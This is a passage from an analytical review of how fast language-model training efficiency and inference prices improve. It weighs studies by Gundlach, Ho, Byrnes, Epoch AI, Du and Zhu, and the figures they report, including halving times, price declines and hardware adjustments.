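They first took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. Most changes affected compute efficiency by less than 2×. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM (an earlier design for language models) to the Transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9×. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7×. Even with generous allowances for innovations they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100×.

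They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In the paper's first version, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. In the revised version, it needed 7.9 and 29 times less.

A gap like this widens with compute whenever two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−p) for the LSTM and as C^(−q) for the Transformer, with q larger than p. The Transformer then needs compute proportional to C^(p/q) to match an LSTM trained with compute C, so its advantage, the ratio of the two, grows as C^(1−p/q). A developer who switched to the Transformer once and then only bought more chips would seem to be making algorithmic progress every year.

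Switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer improves compute efficiency by 352× when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended adds a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360× on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is equivalent to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, which halves the compute needed every 11 months. The paper's first version gave 2.23× a year.

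The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation requires the curves to hold for another five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers but little time scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did find that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller.

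If they are right, there may be no single rate of progress, because the rate depends on the baseline model. A series of ever-larger modern models improves by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2×, so its rate of improvement on that comparison is zero.

Gundlach's later analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, which covers one small scale, found that efficiency improved by about 1.6× a year with data and model size fixed, a halving time of roughly 18 months. Nearly all of this came from using fewer operations, and faster software added only about 1.1× over the whole contest. Including Gundlach's rough estimate of the gains from better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2× a year.

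The speedrun's rate agrees with the earlier experiments' average rate for small models over 2012 to 2023, but it is higher than their rate for the years that both cover. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks only work on tiny models, and that the experiments left out some real innovations.

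### Byrnes's critique and the replies

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and concludes from these experiments that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact. Byrnes thinks that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes better data, post-training and methods for handling longer texts, all of which Byrnes considers important.

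Byrnes also doubts a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 4× a year. Over seven years that would be 16,000×, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. One explanation is double counting. If a company buys more chips, the share of their peak speed that it can use might drop from 60% to 40% before engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but it is already counted in the purchase of the chips. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018.

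As a check, Byrnes roughly breaks down the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimisation and 8× from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that this explanation is possible.

Another commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. Muon, a newer training algorithm, might halve training compute on its own. One of the paper's researchers answered that the study stops in mid-2023 because it was meant to explain an estimate that also stops there. That is a fair defence, but it means the paper offers little evidence about progress since then. Byrnes originally estimated the gains from learning algorithms at 3× to 5×, but raised the figure to 10× after comments like these.

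The best defence of the 8-month estimate is that its data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. The commenter who made this point conceded that time and compute are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. Ho and colleagues' (2024) own tests support that concession. Formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time predicted the losses of held-out models about as well as the formula they chose, so their data can't show whether the gains depend on scale.

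Ho now accepts that scale-dependence probably explains much, but not all, of the measured progress. Models improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales does.

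## How fast the price of running a model falls

Most people who use a language model pay a provider for each token it reads (input) and writes (output) rather than train their own, so for them efficiency means a lower bill for the same performance. Estimates of how fast that bill falls range from less than 2× to 900× a year.

### The cheapest model at each level

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI combined prices with scores on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers set several thresholds, such as GPT-4's score. For each threshold, they kept only the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these record prices. Each price is an average that gives input tokens three times the weight of output tokens.

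Prices fell between 9× and 900× a year, or a halving every 3.8 months at the slowest and every 1.2 months at the fastest. The median was 50× a year, a halving every 2.1 months. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the rate was 40× a year, a halving every 2.3 months. That rate depends on the fitted line, and the actual record-low price fell more slowly, from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27× a year.

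The fastest trends are the least certain because they cover the shortest periods. The 900× figure is for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. It comes from four models, the minimum Epoch AI accepted, released within seven months at prices of $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. Without the last model, Microsoft's Phi 4, a line through the other three falls only about 31× a year.

Prices seem to have fallen faster in 2024. When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onward, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year. But about a year of data is too little to show whether that pace will last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also calls the price study less than ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to training aimed at the benchmarks.

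### From $20 to 7.5 cents

Xiao and colleagues used a similar price series to illustrate the Densing Law. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performs better, cost $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold fall in 20 months. They estimated a halving time of roughly 2.6 months, somewhat shorter than the 3.3 months they found for parameters.

A rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023, so the first tenfold drop took only three months and came from one company's pricing of its own products. Starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a halving time of 3.6 months. The final price of $0.075 also isn't quite comparable, because it was Google's price for input tokens, while Epoch AI's blended price for the same model is $0.13. With the later start and the blended price, the halving time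 becomes 4.3 months. The series shows that prices fell very fast, but it isn't enough to establish a particular rate.

Guido Appenzeller of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, estimated in 2024 that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell about tenfold a year, which is equivalent to halving every 3.6 months.

### Why half the parameters need not mean half the price

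The price of a task depends on more than the size of the model. In an early analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues split the price of a token into the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for that token, and the price per parameter. Including the number of tokens gives:

price per task = active parameters × price per parameter per token × tokens per task

Active parameters matter because the chip has to fetch each one from memory and calculate with it. In an ordinary model, every parameter is active. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*), so it needs about one-eighteenth of the operations of an ordinary model of the same size. A count of total parameters misses this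 saving, although all 671 billion still take up memory.

The price per parameter reflects hardware, software and profit margins. Better serving software can process many users' requests on a chip at once, or use a small model to draft text that the large one checks. Xiao and colleagues credit such improvements for prices falling faster than density rose.

Margins can change without any technical progress. DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power, not cost. That may go too far, since R1 could also have been cheaper to run, but margins very likely explain part of the 27-fold difference.

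The number of tokens per task has become more important with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Epoch AI's 2026 article compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on a low reasoning setting. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

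At that pace, the cost of the task halves about every five months. The price per token, however, rose almost threefold. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that the price of a given capability falls 5× to 10× a year overall, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months.

### Separating algorithms from competition and chips

The researchers behind the early analysis later tried to isolate the part of the price decline that comes from better methods. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper first published in November 2025, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by its price at the time, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this formula:

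log(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β2 gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. The main analysis includes only frontier models, those that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

The table shows the yearly price reduction at each step, with 90% intervals. AIME refers to a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition.

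| Step | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Open models only | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| Open models, after hardware | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues interpret the last row, about 3× a year (a halving time of about seven months), as algorithmic progress in running models. They define algorithmic progress broadly to include better training data and distillation.

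They estimate a much slower overall decline than Epoch AI did in 2025. They attribute the difference to counting all the tokens a model uses, using data that start later, and having almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch AI, they find faster declines at higher scores. For the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest.

Each step towards the 3× figure involves a debatable choice. The first is to keep only frontier models, meaning those that improve on earlier ones, which partly builds a decline into the data. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, prices fell only 1.2× a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.7× on AIME, even before the hardware adjustment. They suggest that developers of the other models had different aims, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the 3× figure describes the best-value models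 available rather than typical ones.

The restriction to open models is meant to remove the effect of competition. Any company can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, whereas the developer of a closed model can charge more until a rival appears. However, the restriction barely changes the result for GPQA Diamond and cuts the AIME result by more than half. A lower margin reduces the price of every token and so should make both benchmarks cheaper by a similar proportion. The difference could be noise, since the intervals overlap widely, or closed models may have become more efficient at mathematics.

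Open models' prices are also an imperfect guide to costs. A reader of the early analysis pointed out that hosting companies make trade-offs between price and speed. The researchers agreed and said that using the cheapest host for each model should reduce the problem.

For the hardware step, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fell 30% a year, so they divided by 1.43. But their source, an Epoch AI analysis, found that performance per dollar improved by about 30% a year, which lowers costs by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5× and 3.6×.

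Newer data would change the figure again, to about 3.1×, if we divide by Epoch AI's estimate that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Dividing by two would leave only about 2.3×, which probably overcorrects because hosting companies don't replace all their chips at once.

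Hardware can also become more expensive. In 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip had risen 40% as demand jumped. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026. When rents rise, prices per token can stay flat even if models and software become more efficient.

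The group reasoned that hosts run old and new models on the same current chips, so its early analysis used mid-2025 prices for models of all ages and made no hardware adjustment. For open models, a regression on MMLU-Pro scores showed prices falling about 3× to 4× a year, while tracking the cheapest model in each band of scores gave about 12×. The 3× figure is therefore reasonable but near the low end of what the group's methods produce.

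Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, because the models were larger or generated more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast when they held the cost of the benchmark fixed.

### Coding tasks and market tiers

Costs have fallen much faster on some coding benchmarks. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a 64-fold drop per year. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, and Llama-3.3-70B later matched its score for about $0.0014. Different ways of fitting the WeirdML data give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months. Estimates for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, range from 1.0 to 2.4 months but are based on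 only about a year of data.

These figures count every token a model uses, so token counts alone can't explain why *The Price of Progress* found slower declines. The starting point may matter more, because each WeirdML series begins when a model first reaches a score, and that model is often an expensive flagship. The rate then includes the steep drop when the first cheap competitor is released. The data also use 2025 prices for open models from their release dates onwards, which makes the early decline look too fast for those models.

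Du's data on list prices suggest a far slower decline. Du sorted models into tiers, largely by price: economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and flagships more than $5. Prices halved every 13 months in the economy tier, 19 months in the middle tier and 43 months among flagships. These trends fit the data poorly, and time explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices.

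Performance within a tier improves over time. A flagship from 2026 is far more capable than one from 2023, so a buyer who pays the same price gets more. When a given level of performance becomes cheap enough, it moves down a tier, so much of the decline in its price doesn't appear within any single tier. Du separately estimates that the price of equivalent quality fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, which is about 6× a year, or a halving every 4.6 months. This is slower than any trend in Epoch AI's 2025 price study but fits the rough 5× to 10× a year in its 2026 article.

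### Slower declines in 2026

The newest price data show a much slower decline than most of the fixed-performance estimates above. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year (1.7×), halving every 16 months. The 95% interval runs from about 1.1× to 2.4× a year. The price didn't fall between January and July 2026.

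Zhu's rate is slower partly because the index covers the whole market, while most other studies follow only the cheapest model at each level of capability. Many models stay on sale long after something cheaper and better appears, and their prices hardly change. Zhu followed the same models from month to month and found that their prices fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. An OECD index that also adjusts for quality, which Zhu cites, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, a halving every nine or ten months.

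Zhu's rate depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six barely changed the model rankings, but it cut the estimated decline by about half under two of Zhu's three methods. The index also doesn't include discounts, so prices for large customers may have fallen faster than it shows.

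A launch in July 2026 shows how hard it is to hold performance fixed when comparing prices. OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Luna at one-fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Luna won on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lost on 14. On a test of recall from long texts, it scored 41.3% against the older model's 81.5%. If the two models had performed equally well, the price for that level of performance would have halved about every month.

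The cost of a completed task may still be falling quickly. Zhu cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman that this cost has fallen about 13× a year since 2023, halving every 3.2 months. The estimate allows for different reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's own data neither confirm nor contradict it, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier and rely on token counts measured once, in mid-2026.
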